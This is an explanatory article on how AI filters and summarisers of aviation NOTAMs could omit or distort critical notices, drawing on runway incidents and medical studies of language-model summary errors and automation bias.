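Two other Virgin Australia crews had made the opposite mistake the year before. The notice was relevant to them, but they should have responded to it differently. ATSB's *Flights land at Darwin with reduced landing distances available after misinterpreted NOTAMs* reports that the airport had moved the threshold of runway 29, but the crews applied the notice to runway 11, the same pavement in the other direction. The ATSB gives their touchdown points as 1,153 and 932 metres along the runway, so they gave up available landing distance while heading towards works at the far end.

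### Where an AI filter could go wrong in the same way

These incidents can't show how often an AI filter would fail. They involved human judgement, and investigators studied them because something had gone wrong. The dispatchers also left the notice in the package, so the pilots could still have found it, which they couldn't do if a tool hid it. But an airline could correct a software rule for every flight at once, whereas Malaysia Airlines had to remind its dispatchers and change their training.

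A language model told to identify notices that could stop a flight from leaving as planned would use the same wrong criterion as the Melbourne dispatchers. Training it on dispatchers' choices wouldn't necessarily help, since it would learn to leave out the same notices, much as a hospital filter trained on overrides learns what doctors ignore. A criterion that works for one reader can also be wrong for another. EUROCONTROL's tool picks out notices that require a change to its data, which suits its staff but wouldn't help a pilot decide which runway length to select.

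A better filter would start from a list of the decisions the reader has to make. For a take-off, these include which runway to use, where on it to start, and how much thrust to set. The filter could then show any notice that might change one of these decisions, even if the flight can still leave on time with its full load.

Software can also have the right criterion but lack information about the plan. In Brisbane, it would have needed data showing that the captain had chosen the intersection. The same problem arises with times, as when a delay brought Air Canada 759 to San Francisco after a runway had closed. The Bamboo flight was scheduled to depart at 22:30, five minutes before the shortened runway came into use, and the pilots said this may have led them to overlook the notice at first. A program that compared only those two times would have dropped the notice.

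But the flight was scheduled to leave the gate at 22:30 and take off later. According to the airport's broadcast, all runways would be closed from 22:25 to 22:35, after which runway 34 would open with its reduced length. Even if the flight had left the gate on time, it would have had to wait for the shortened runway. To work this out, a filter needs the expected take-off time and the closure details.

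Some notices are critical only in combination. While runway 34 was shortened for the works, Melbourne Airport also closed its other runway, which is 2,286 metres long. Suppose a plane needs 2,200 metres to take off. If the airport closes only the other runway, the plane can use the full length of runway 34, and if it shortens only runway 34, the plane can use the other one. If the airport does both, the plane can't take off. A filter that assessed each notice separately, assuming everything else was normal, would mark neither as critical.

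Checking combinations soon becomes a large task, since a package of 120 notices contains 7,140 possible pairs, though most are unrelated. A language model that reads the whole package might spot the important pairs, but tests that score one notice at a time won't show whether it does. Some relevant facts aren't in NOTAMs at all. For example, one of the Bamboo plane's eight brakes was out of use, which matters more on a short runway.

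### What an all-clear statement does

The Bamboo dispatcher's email was an all-clear statement, a line telling the operator that nothing significant applies. The ATSB thought the email very likely contributed to the crew's expectation of a normal take-off, because the delays had made the pilots rely more on the dispatcher's information. The pilots said the email had influenced them.

It is hard to tell how much difference the email made. The Malaysia Airlines crew made the same mistake without an all-clear, and the Bamboo pilots were also short of time. Pilots explaining an error afterwards may also give a misleading message more weight than it had at the time. But even a small effect would have been harmful, because the email discouraged the crew from rechecking the notices when time pressure already gave them a reason not to.

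A message can also give an all-clear by accident. *Boeing 777-300ER, A6-EBC, incorrect thrust and configuration for take-off*, by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission, describes an Emirates flight that left Auckland in March 2007 with 357 passengers. The pilots had the correct information about a shortened runway but had earlier landed while its full length was temporarily available. The airport's broadcast included the phrase "normal operations", which referred to something else. The pilots began the take-off with too little thrust, then applied full power when they saw work vehicles ahead. The plane lifted off about 190 metres before the temporary end of the runway.

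To check an all-clear, readers have to read every notice, not just a highlighted one, and they have little reason to do so if the filter is usually right. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 flights have one critical notice, and a filter finds 95 of these notices with no false alarms. It would give all-clears to the other 905 flights, and 5 of those all-clears would be wrong. A pilot who checked every all-clear would find it correct about 180 times out of 181 and could reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

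In practice, the errors might be less evenly spread. A filter that used the Melbourne dispatchers' weight test would give a false all-clear, night after night, to every flight that could manage with the shortened runway. Its overall record might still look excellent, because most airports don't have a shortened runway on most nights.

Bamboo has since told its dispatchers to stop advising crews that there are no special NOTAMs and to refer crews to the notices instead. Dispatchers must also tell crews directly about any notice that affects performance, including notices of reduced runway length. This removes the false reassurance, though pilots still have to read the full list for anything the dispatcher doesn't mention.

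The dispatcher can also limit the statement to what they have checked. "No weight limit with runway 34 cut to 2,089 metres" is short and accurate, and the Bamboo crew would have learned of the change from it. But the Brisbane note was limited in this way, to landing weight on a named runway, and the captain still took it as a broader all-clear. An instruction to select the shortened runway for 19L would have been harder to misunderstand. Virgin Australia has since introduced standard dispatcher notes that focus on the threat to the crew, and its performance program now lists shortened runways ahead of the normal ones.

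## What language models leave out or change when they summarise

A filter can put the right notice at the top of a briefing and still mislead the pilot if the summary omits the hours of a closure or an exception to it. The companies selling NOTAM summaries launched them without saying how often the summaries omit such details. The best measurements come from medicine, where doctors have checked AI-written summaries against patients' records and transcripts of consultations.

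### Five losses from one notice

Suppose an airport issues the following notice, which is invented and written out in plain English:

*Runway 09/27 closed Monday to Friday 22:00–04:00 except for emergency landings. Expected to reopen at 04:00. At other times, first 400 metres of runway 09 not available for landing.*

A second invented notice closes the airport's other runway, 18/36, during the same hours on Saturdays and Sundays. A summary of the two could go wrong in at least five ways:

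| Loss | What the pilot reads | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole notice omitted | "Runway 18/36 closed Saturday and Sunday 22:00–04:00", and nothing else | A crew plans to land on 09/27 on Tuesday night |
| Detail omitted | The closure of 09/27, without the 400 metres | A daytime crew plans to use the full length |
| Qualifier lost | "Reopens at 04:00" | A crew due at 04:05 takes no extra fuel for a delay |
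| Distortion | "Last 400 metres of runway 09 not available" | A daytime crew touches down on the part that is out of use |
| Wrong merging | "Runways 09/27 and 18/36 closed 22:00–04:00" | A crew diverts on Tuesday night although 18/36 is open |

A lost qualifier is hard to classify because it is an omission, since a word or two is missing, but also a distortion, since the loss turns a forecast into a promise. Medical researchers usually call any unsupported content a hallucination, whether the model invented it or garbled something real. Two teams can therefore count the same error under different categories.

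Doctors have seen most of these losses in practice. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected ten doctors' comments on 147 summaries of patients' charts for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026). One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note had described it as severe.

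*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* covers 31 summaries of calls about heart-attack patients. Several times, the model recorded a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. Two summaries put events in the wrong order.

Models can also confuse similar names. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on a stroke procedure, and about three-quarters of the hallucinations gave the wrong side or the wrong blood vessel. The researchers suspect that the models combined similar terms incorrectly. These were small models, but any model could make the same mistake with a briefing that keeps mentioning runways 28L and 28R.

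### Error rates in medical summaries

One of the largest hand-checked samples comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly written by GPT-4 from mock consultations between doctors and actors. They recruited 50 doctors and had two compare each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

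The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, or 3.45% of all transcript sentences. They classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major ones and only 84 major hallucinations. Per note, the doctors found about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations. The gap looks smaller in the headline percentages because omissions are measured against the number of sentences in the transcript and hallucinations against the number in the note, which is far lower.

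Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same consultations, in which notes written by people had about four omissions and one error each. On those figures, GPT-4 and the human writers omitted about as much. Asgari and colleagues also say that their best prompts beat the human rates, but they compare the model's major errors with human errors of every kind. With minor omissions included, their two best prompts left 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note, still below four but much closer to it. They also refined the prompts on the same consultations they used for scoring, which may make the results look better than they are. In one experiment they had clinicians write notes, which had fewer omissions than the model's but slightly more hallucinations. The whole team worked for Tortus AI, and the starting prompts came from the company's product.

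*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares doctors with a language model more directly. A discharge summary records a hospital stay for the patient's next doctor. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo use hospital notes to summarise 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Then 22 doctors rated these summaries and the ones doctors had originally written, without knowing which was which. Two hospital doctors checked each pair for errors.

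| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Errors that could cause permanent harm or worse, in 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |

The model omitted twice as much as the doctors, but the reviewers liked both sets of summaries equally. They found the model's more concise and less comprehensive. Most errors were minor. Only 11 had the potential for permanent harm, 6 by the model (about 2% of its errors) and 5 by the doctors (about 3% of theirs). All but one of the 11 were omissions, including all 5 by the doctors. A hospital that replaced its doctors' summaries with the model's would have had more omissions overall but about as many serious ones, though with so few serious errors, chance could have greatly affected this comparison.

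Other tests of GPT-4 also found more omissions than hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47 of 100 summaries left out something clinically relevant and 42 contained a hallucination. The ten doctors in Kahl and colleagues' study complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinations 5 times. Doctors can spot a wrong statement more easily than a missing one, so the 46 complaints probably undercount the omissions.

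### Results from 2026

Models newer than GPT-4 still leave things out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, summarise 25 hospital stays. Their software picked out sentences in the hospital notes that a doctor's summary would probably have covered but the model's did not. Two clinicians then reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each stay. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful.

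This doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro omits more than GPT-4 did. A hospital stay produces far more text than one consultation, about 580 sentences per stay in Lin and colleagues' data. The software also showed the clinicians likely omissions, and one clinician's agreement was enough to count an omission. But the clinicians saw only ten candidates from this software per stay, so there could have been more omissions.

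Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial products that listen to a consultation and write the note. They gave the products the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The rate was 24.8% excluding invented identity details and dates, which a hospital's own records would usually supply. One note recorded a treatment as delivered although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

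Omissions made up only 23.1% of these failures, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits of similar tools. Most of the gap could come from the counting method. Fox and colleagues used an AI model to look for errors, then told that model and one from another company to reject every finding they defensibly could. When they re-examined a fifth of the notes with a lenient instruction, 79.0% of findings survived, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the notes in that sample contained a failure.

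Doctors' judgements suggest that the failures in the strict count are mostly real, but that it misses others. A doctor on the team agreed with 20 of 21 findings that the models had accepted, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But the first doctor also judged all nine rejected findings in a sample to be real failures. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs error rates measured in the same way, which published studies rarely offer. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives reported hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

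The most favourable recent result comes from a pilot at Stanford. In August 2025, 11 doctors began receiving AI-written summaries by email each morning, which they could use, edit or ignore, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. The researchers concluded that such tools may bring "minimal safety risk", according to epocrates, a medical news service. But the researchers relied on the doctors to report safety problems, so any omissions the doctors overlooked would have gone unreported.

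### Summaries that claim more than their source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for lost qualifiers. They checked whether the summaries turned results about particular groups into general claims, past-tense findings into present-tense ones, or findings into recommendations.

One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, whether or not they were taking certain other medicines. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. It left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the claim of safety.

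Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how much more common these conclusions were in the summaries, in percentage points, when the model was simply asked to summarise and when it was also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
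| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made matters worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why, but the result suggests that adding "be accurate" to a summariser's instructions may make its summaries worse. They also compared some of the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for other doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

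Many of these changes are mild. A summary counted as broader if it said that coffee "does not" increase irregular heartbeats where the original said "did not". The rates therefore show how often models widened a claim, and the share that could mislead a doctor is probably much smaller. The models tested are also out of date. *SciZoom* (2026) provides newer but indirect evidence. It found that hedging words such as "may" and "possibly" had become 22.8% rarer in the abstracts of AI papers since language models came into wide use. Models may be removing caution, though researchers could also be writing more confidently themselves.

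In a NOTAM, the equivalent words are "expected", "may" and "subject to", and they tell a pilot when to carry a backup plan.

### Why models leave things out

Some information never reaches the model. The chart tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including the summary it wrote. The doctors complained about technical limits like this 27 times, and one said the tool had room for only two notes.

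Even when the whole input fits in its context window, a model may make less use of the middle of a long input than of the beginning and end. If so, the software could miss a closure on page 8 of 27, much as Air Canada's first officer did. The evidence from medicine is more about length than position, because long records differ from short ones in many ways. A better test would move one notice from the top of a list of 120 to the middle and check whether the summary still includes it.

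Models may also favour what is typical. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports that models did badly at capturing patients' personal circumstances and values, and suggests that this is because medical training data is mostly biomedical. A test on images gives this conjecture some support. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers removed an essential part of the subject from each of 452 images and asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, correctly answered that it wasn't for 39.6% to 70.1% of the images, compared with 97.6% for people. When the models were wrong, they more often called the part clearly visible than hard to see, as if they were describing what such a picture usually contains. A summariser with the same habit might describe an unusual closure as an ordinary one.

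What a model leaves out also depends on its instructions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate danger such as a collapsed lung. The models almost always mentioned the danger when asked for all significant findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. One flagship model in Shin's wider tests resisted the effect. Other AI models judged the answers, with spot checks by Shin. It is debatable whether omitting the danger is an error when the request was only about the nodule, but an airline that asks for a summary of "notices affecting landing" could miss a hazard on the taxiway in the same way.

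Pressure for brevity is the most obvious explanation, and it fits the San Francisco study, where the model's summaries were less detailed and more concise. In *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models*, GPT-4 made the opposite trade-off, scoring higher than junior doctors for information and lower for conciseness. Asgari and colleagues showed that a model can also stay brief and omit less. Two of their prompts asked for an "ultra-concise" note, but the later one also required specific items, such as drug allergies, doses and symptoms the patient did not have. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. A prompt for summarising runway notices might require hours, days, distances and exceptions.

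### Why models don't catch their own omissions

A model could in principle compare its draft with the source and put back whatever was missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this task. They removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both versions and asked what was missing.

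Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model at finding what had been removed from a text, with an average F1 score of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but 30.9% on code. When Fu and colleagues added lines to poems instead of removing them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 99.5% at finding the added lines, compared with between 30% and 74% for removed lines. They did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they could miss a single exception dropped from a summary.

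Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is how language models process text. The models use a mechanism called attention to work out which parts of their input bear on one another, and a deleted line leaves nothing for attention to connect to. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look. Nobody can mark the gaps in a real summary without already knowing what is missing.

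A newer test, reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), is closer to real summaries. An AI checker scored medical notes against the transcript of the consultation. Each flawed note differed from a correct version by one error. Across eight setups, the checker gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. The checker could not use extended reasoning in the main tests, which may have made it less accurate.

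The checker did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Either would be useful as an extra check, but both missed most of the notes with omissions.

Having the model list facts before it writes can also increase omissions. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the facts from a transcript and write the note from that list, so any fact missing from the list couldn't be included in the note. This method produced 47 major omissions, compared with 24 when GPT-4 was prompted to write from the transcript.

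### What better models can fix

Newer models have largely removed the limit on input length. Kahl and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 can take in 400,000 tokens, about 50 times as many as the tool they tested. Garbled details, incorrect merging and lost qualifiers should also become rarer, because each is a plain error that a more capable model could avoid. It is hard to tell how fast these errors are declining, because the studies differ too much in their records and standards to show a trend. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, several of the newer models overgeneralised more than older ones.

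A tool that translates one NOTAM at a time does not have to leave anything out. Plain English is usually longer than the code, so a faithful version of the invented runway notice would be longer than the original. If the translation omits the exception for emergency landings, the model has made a mistake, and developers can aim for a rate of such omissions near zero.

A summary of a whole briefing has to leave things out to be worth reading. Doctors routinely do this when they summarise hospital notes. In the 5,000 hospital stays that Lin and colleagues used, the doctors' summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9% of the sentences in the notes, and 63.5% of the sentences had no bearing on the summary.

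Suppose the notices for a flight contain 60 separate facts and a summary has room for 15. If each of the other 45 is critical for one flight in 200, about one flight in five will be missing a critical fact. A better model might choose so well that each fact it leaves out is critical for only one flight in 2,000. About one flight in 45 would still be missing something critical, without the model having misread a word. (These figures are invented and assume that the facts matter independently of one another.)

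The model also needs a standard for judging which details are important. In Fox and colleagues' tests, two leading models graded the importance of the same medical details and agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A different pair of models, given written grading rules, reached 0.66. Even good rules may suit only some readers. Kahl and colleagues think some of their tool's omissions occurred because it used one fixed prompt for both emergency doctors and family doctors, who look for different things in a chart. For a pilot, the standard has to take into account the flight plan, including the runway entry and the take-off time.

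## Who notices a missing notice

To notice an omission, someone has to know both what the issuer published and what the operator saw, and hardly anyone knows both while there is still time to act.

| Who could notice | What they would have to see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | The source text, or other evidence of the hazard | Before acting, if they check |
| A colleague using the same tool | The same, because both screens have the same gap | Before acting, if they check |
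| A colleague using another source | The notice, and a sign that the operator doesn't know about it | Before or during the action |
| The issuer | The operator's screen, or a plane on the closed runway | Usually afterwards |
| The vendor | The source text beside the summary, and the operator's plan | At any time, if it looks |
| People exposed to the hazard | The hazard itself, or their own records | Often during the event |
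| The investigator | A record of what the tool displayed | After the event |

The reader has the earliest chance, and most of the research is about readers.

### When the aid gives no prompt

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people overlook events because a computer didn't mention them. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students in a simplified flight simulation used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their plane passed a point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

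There were 100 events, and the aid gave no prompt for six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%, although both groups had the same gauges and the same map. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which would mean about 2.1 misses, but the group's overall score only adds up with 2.44.)

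The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because they did much better on the events it announced.

On average, the aided students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it even though they underestimated it, and those who said it let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events.

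Pilots might do better than these students, who were new to the task and had ten seconds to react to a gauge. But the students could check the aid by glancing at the same screen, whereas a pilot with a filtered briefing has to open and read another text.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of highly automated aircraft simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. So an airline probably can't get the same benefit by reminding pilots that they are responsible for reading every notice.

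Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The students had to keep following the target while they watched the gauges. A pilot with five minutes to plan the next flight is in a similar position and also has the most reason to use a filter.

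### Rare omissions are harder to spot

People are also bad at finding things that seldom appear. A 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that rarity might help explain why airport screeners and radiologists miss so much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a later test with players of an airport-screening game. They spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

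The effect could be large in medicine. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at around 20% or 30%, and suggests that about half of those misses might be due to how rare the cancers are rather than a poor image or a careless radiologist.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, so they may have seen the target and answered too fast. If that explains most of the effect, making readers pause would help.

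These were all searches of pictures, so the percentages won't carry over to text, but the general problem probably will. In the invented example of 10,000 notices, only one in 1,800 of the hidden notices was critical, or about 0.06%. A pilot scrolling through them would be looking for something rarer than the rarest items in the game.

A better filter makes the remaining omissions harder to notice. Suppose developers reduce serious omissions from one summary in 100 to one in 1,000. Readers have fewer omissions to catch, but those who check will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000 and will be less prepared for the time something is missing.

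### Doctors checking AI drafts

Hospitals generally treat an AI-written note as a draft and expect the doctor to correct it. Kahl and colleagues likewise hold the doctor responsible for checking a chart summary, given the current state of the technology.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces wrong words, which a reader can see. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to find because the doctor has to recognise what is absent. Maxim Topaz similarly advises in The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

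*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. At least an hour later, they edited AI drafts for the same cases, which cut the median time from 69.5 seconds to 32. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed this, but the least experienced one left it in.

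An audit also found six omissions in the drafts. The researchers checked whether the doctors had removed the invented treatment, but they don't report checking whether the doctors had restored the six missing items. Instead, they looked at the notes the doctors had written by hand. In 21 of 36 cases, the doctors had left out the same item, so Song and colleagues think the items weren't critical to safety. That is plausible, though in the other 15 cases a doctor had thought the item worth including.

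Independent doctors rated the AI drafts slightly more complete than the edited versions, with average scores of 4.34 and 4.23 out of 5. Notes written entirely by hand scored 4.03. Editing made the drafts more concise, so the doctors who edited them probably removed more than they added.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured directly how well doctors find omissions. Three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources and marked any important sentence the summary had left out. In 38 reviews without further help, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took about 11 minutes per review. One clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%.

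All three clinicians were co-authors who knew they were looking for missing content, so doctors in ordinary practice would probably find fewer omissions. On the other hand, the list of omissions that counted was generated by GPT-5, using summaries written by people as a guide. The clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these were on that list. Some of the others may have been real omissions too.

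The clinicians also removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences the AI had made up. Marking a missing sentence and rewriting a false one aren't quite the same task. Still, the similar rates suggest that people who are deliberately looking for omissions can find them about as well as they find false statements, although it is difficult to get people to look.

In the other 37 reviews, the clinicians had software that highlighted possible omissions. They marked 60.3% of the omissions, an improvement that could be due to chance. Bedi and colleagues' headline figure of 79.0% also counts omissions that the software highlighted but the clinician didn't mark. The clinicians marked only about half of the sentences the software highlighted.

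Radiologists did better in a proofreading test described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Researchers planted common errors in 200 reports, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions between left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. These totals combine omissions with much more visible errors such as misspellings, so they don't show how many omissions the radiologists caught.

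*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which experience also helped, but only partly. They read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists could compare wrong advice with the image, but when a notice is omitted, the reader has no advice to question.

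### The original is one tap away

Vendors often reply that readers can always check the source text, as pilots can in ForeFlight's ClearNOTAMs. That access is better than none, but it only helps if pilots tap to see it. There appears to be no published figure for how often they do, though ForeFlight could presumably count the taps.

Evidence from medicine suggests that links can be too much work to use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, point out that the citations in AI answers to clinical questions often lead to broad texts that busy clinicians can't check efficiently. They tested having the model put an exact quotation beside each claim, but the quotations often failed to support every detail.

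Even perfect quotations wouldn't reveal an omission. For example, a notice might close a runway on weekdays except for emergency landings. If the summary mentions only the closure, the software can quote the part of the notice that supports it. But the summary makes no claim about the exception, so there is no quotation to check.

The known case of a user catching a ClearNOTAMs error comes from a reader's comment under iPad Pilot News' *ForeFlight Introduces ClearNOTAMs*. The reader said the app had mistranslated the alternate minimums in a notice about an instrument approach. Alternate minimums are the weather conditions that an airport must be forecast to meet for a pilot to name it as a backup destination. The reader wrote that they caught the error because something "just doesn't look right." They compared the summary with the FAA's site and reported the error, which they say ForeFlight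 acknowledged.

This is one reader's comment, so it can't show how often the app makes mistakes. The pilot checked because they knew roughly what alternate minimums should look like, and these were different. If the summary had left out the alternate minimums and covered only the approach, it could have looked normal.

As an invented example, suppose a pilot always opens the source text when a summary looks odd, and opens it one time in ten otherwise. If half of all distortions make the summary look odd and no omissions do, the pilot will open the source text for 55% of distortions and 10% of omissions. If the pilot then spots half of the omissions when comparing the texts, as the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study did, the pilot will find 5% of all omissions.

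The total number of taps would therefore be a poor measure of safety. ForeFlight would need to know how often pilots open the source text when the summary has left something out but nothing looks wrong.

Omissions sometimes leave a clue. A summary that says "other restrictions as before" may make a pilot wonder what the restrictions were, and a regular visitor to an airport may remember works that the briefing doesn't mention. Fox and colleagues describe a medical note whose conclusion cites an examination finding that the examination section no longer contains. A careful doctor could notice the mismatch, though the AI checkers in their study did not.

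### Colleagues

Two people with the same filtered briefing are missing the same notices, so checking with each other won't reveal the omission. The Melbourne pilots' separate calculations agreed for a similar reason.

In Skitka's follow-up experiment, even a colleague who could see the hazard independently didn't help much. The experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the automated aid. Both students in each pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid didn't announce, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals.

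If a student working alone missed about 31% of these events and a partner independently missed the same share, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events. A difference that large should have shown up with 96 crews, so the partners weren't checking independently. They may have been relying on the aid, on each other, or both.

Skitka also tried telling some students that they must verify the aid's instructions, adding "Verify" to its messages, and training some students about automation bias. None of these reduced the number of events students missed. The training did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, from an average of 3.84 out of six with normal training to 2.59. When the aid misses an event, it shows no instruction for people to verify and no message that could include the word "Verify".

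A colleague with a different source is more useful. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI tool that summarises hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. The pilot covered 100 general medicine admissions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by doctors. Attending physicians (senior doctors) then reviewed the summaries and flagged more inaccuracies in the AI ones.

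The senior doctors may have been more careful, or they may have known the patients well enough to see what was wrong. Either way, the hospital found the errors because a second person read the text.

In aviation, the equivalent might be a dispatcher or an air traffic controller. Either may know about a closure that a filter has hidden from the crew, but they also have to realise that the crew doesn't know. Crews seldom announce which notices they have read, and asking them may not help. The Bamboo crew wrongly told a controller that they had the latest airport information. A crew that had read a faulty summary would say the same thing, believing it to be true.

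A controller is more likely to notice that a crew has missed a notice if the crew says something that conflicts with it, such as asking to use a closed runway. If the missing detail affects only a choice made inside the cockpit, such as the take-off thrust, the controller may hear nothing unusual before the plane starts to move.

### Issuers and vendors

An airport knows what it published but doesn't see what each airline's software did with the notice. To find an omission before an incident, the airport would have to check whether its notices appear in the apps and briefings pilots use.

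This might be practical for translations of single notices. An airport may have only a few dozen notices in force, and its staff know which details matter. But they couldn't tell whether an airline's settings had moved a notice to a supplement, or whether a summary of a whole briefing had left it out for a particular flight.

The vendor is in a better position to notice omissions because it has the source text and the summary for every notice and can compare them before a pilot sees either. But it usually can't reliably judge which missing details mattered to which operator, and it may rely on users to tell it.

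Users provide very little feedback. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 doctors used an AI tool for 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. That could be a reasonable sample if they had chosen the notes at random, but even then they could report only the omissions they noticed.

The vendor in that pilot also reported the percentage of each note that doctors edited. This figure rises when a doctor deletes an invented sentence or adds a missing fact, but not when the doctor overlooks a missing fact. A vendor that treats fewer edits as a sign of quality would count a note with an overlooked omission as a success. At NYU Langone, it would have preferred the summaries in which senior doctors found more inaccuracies.

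### The people exposed to the hazard

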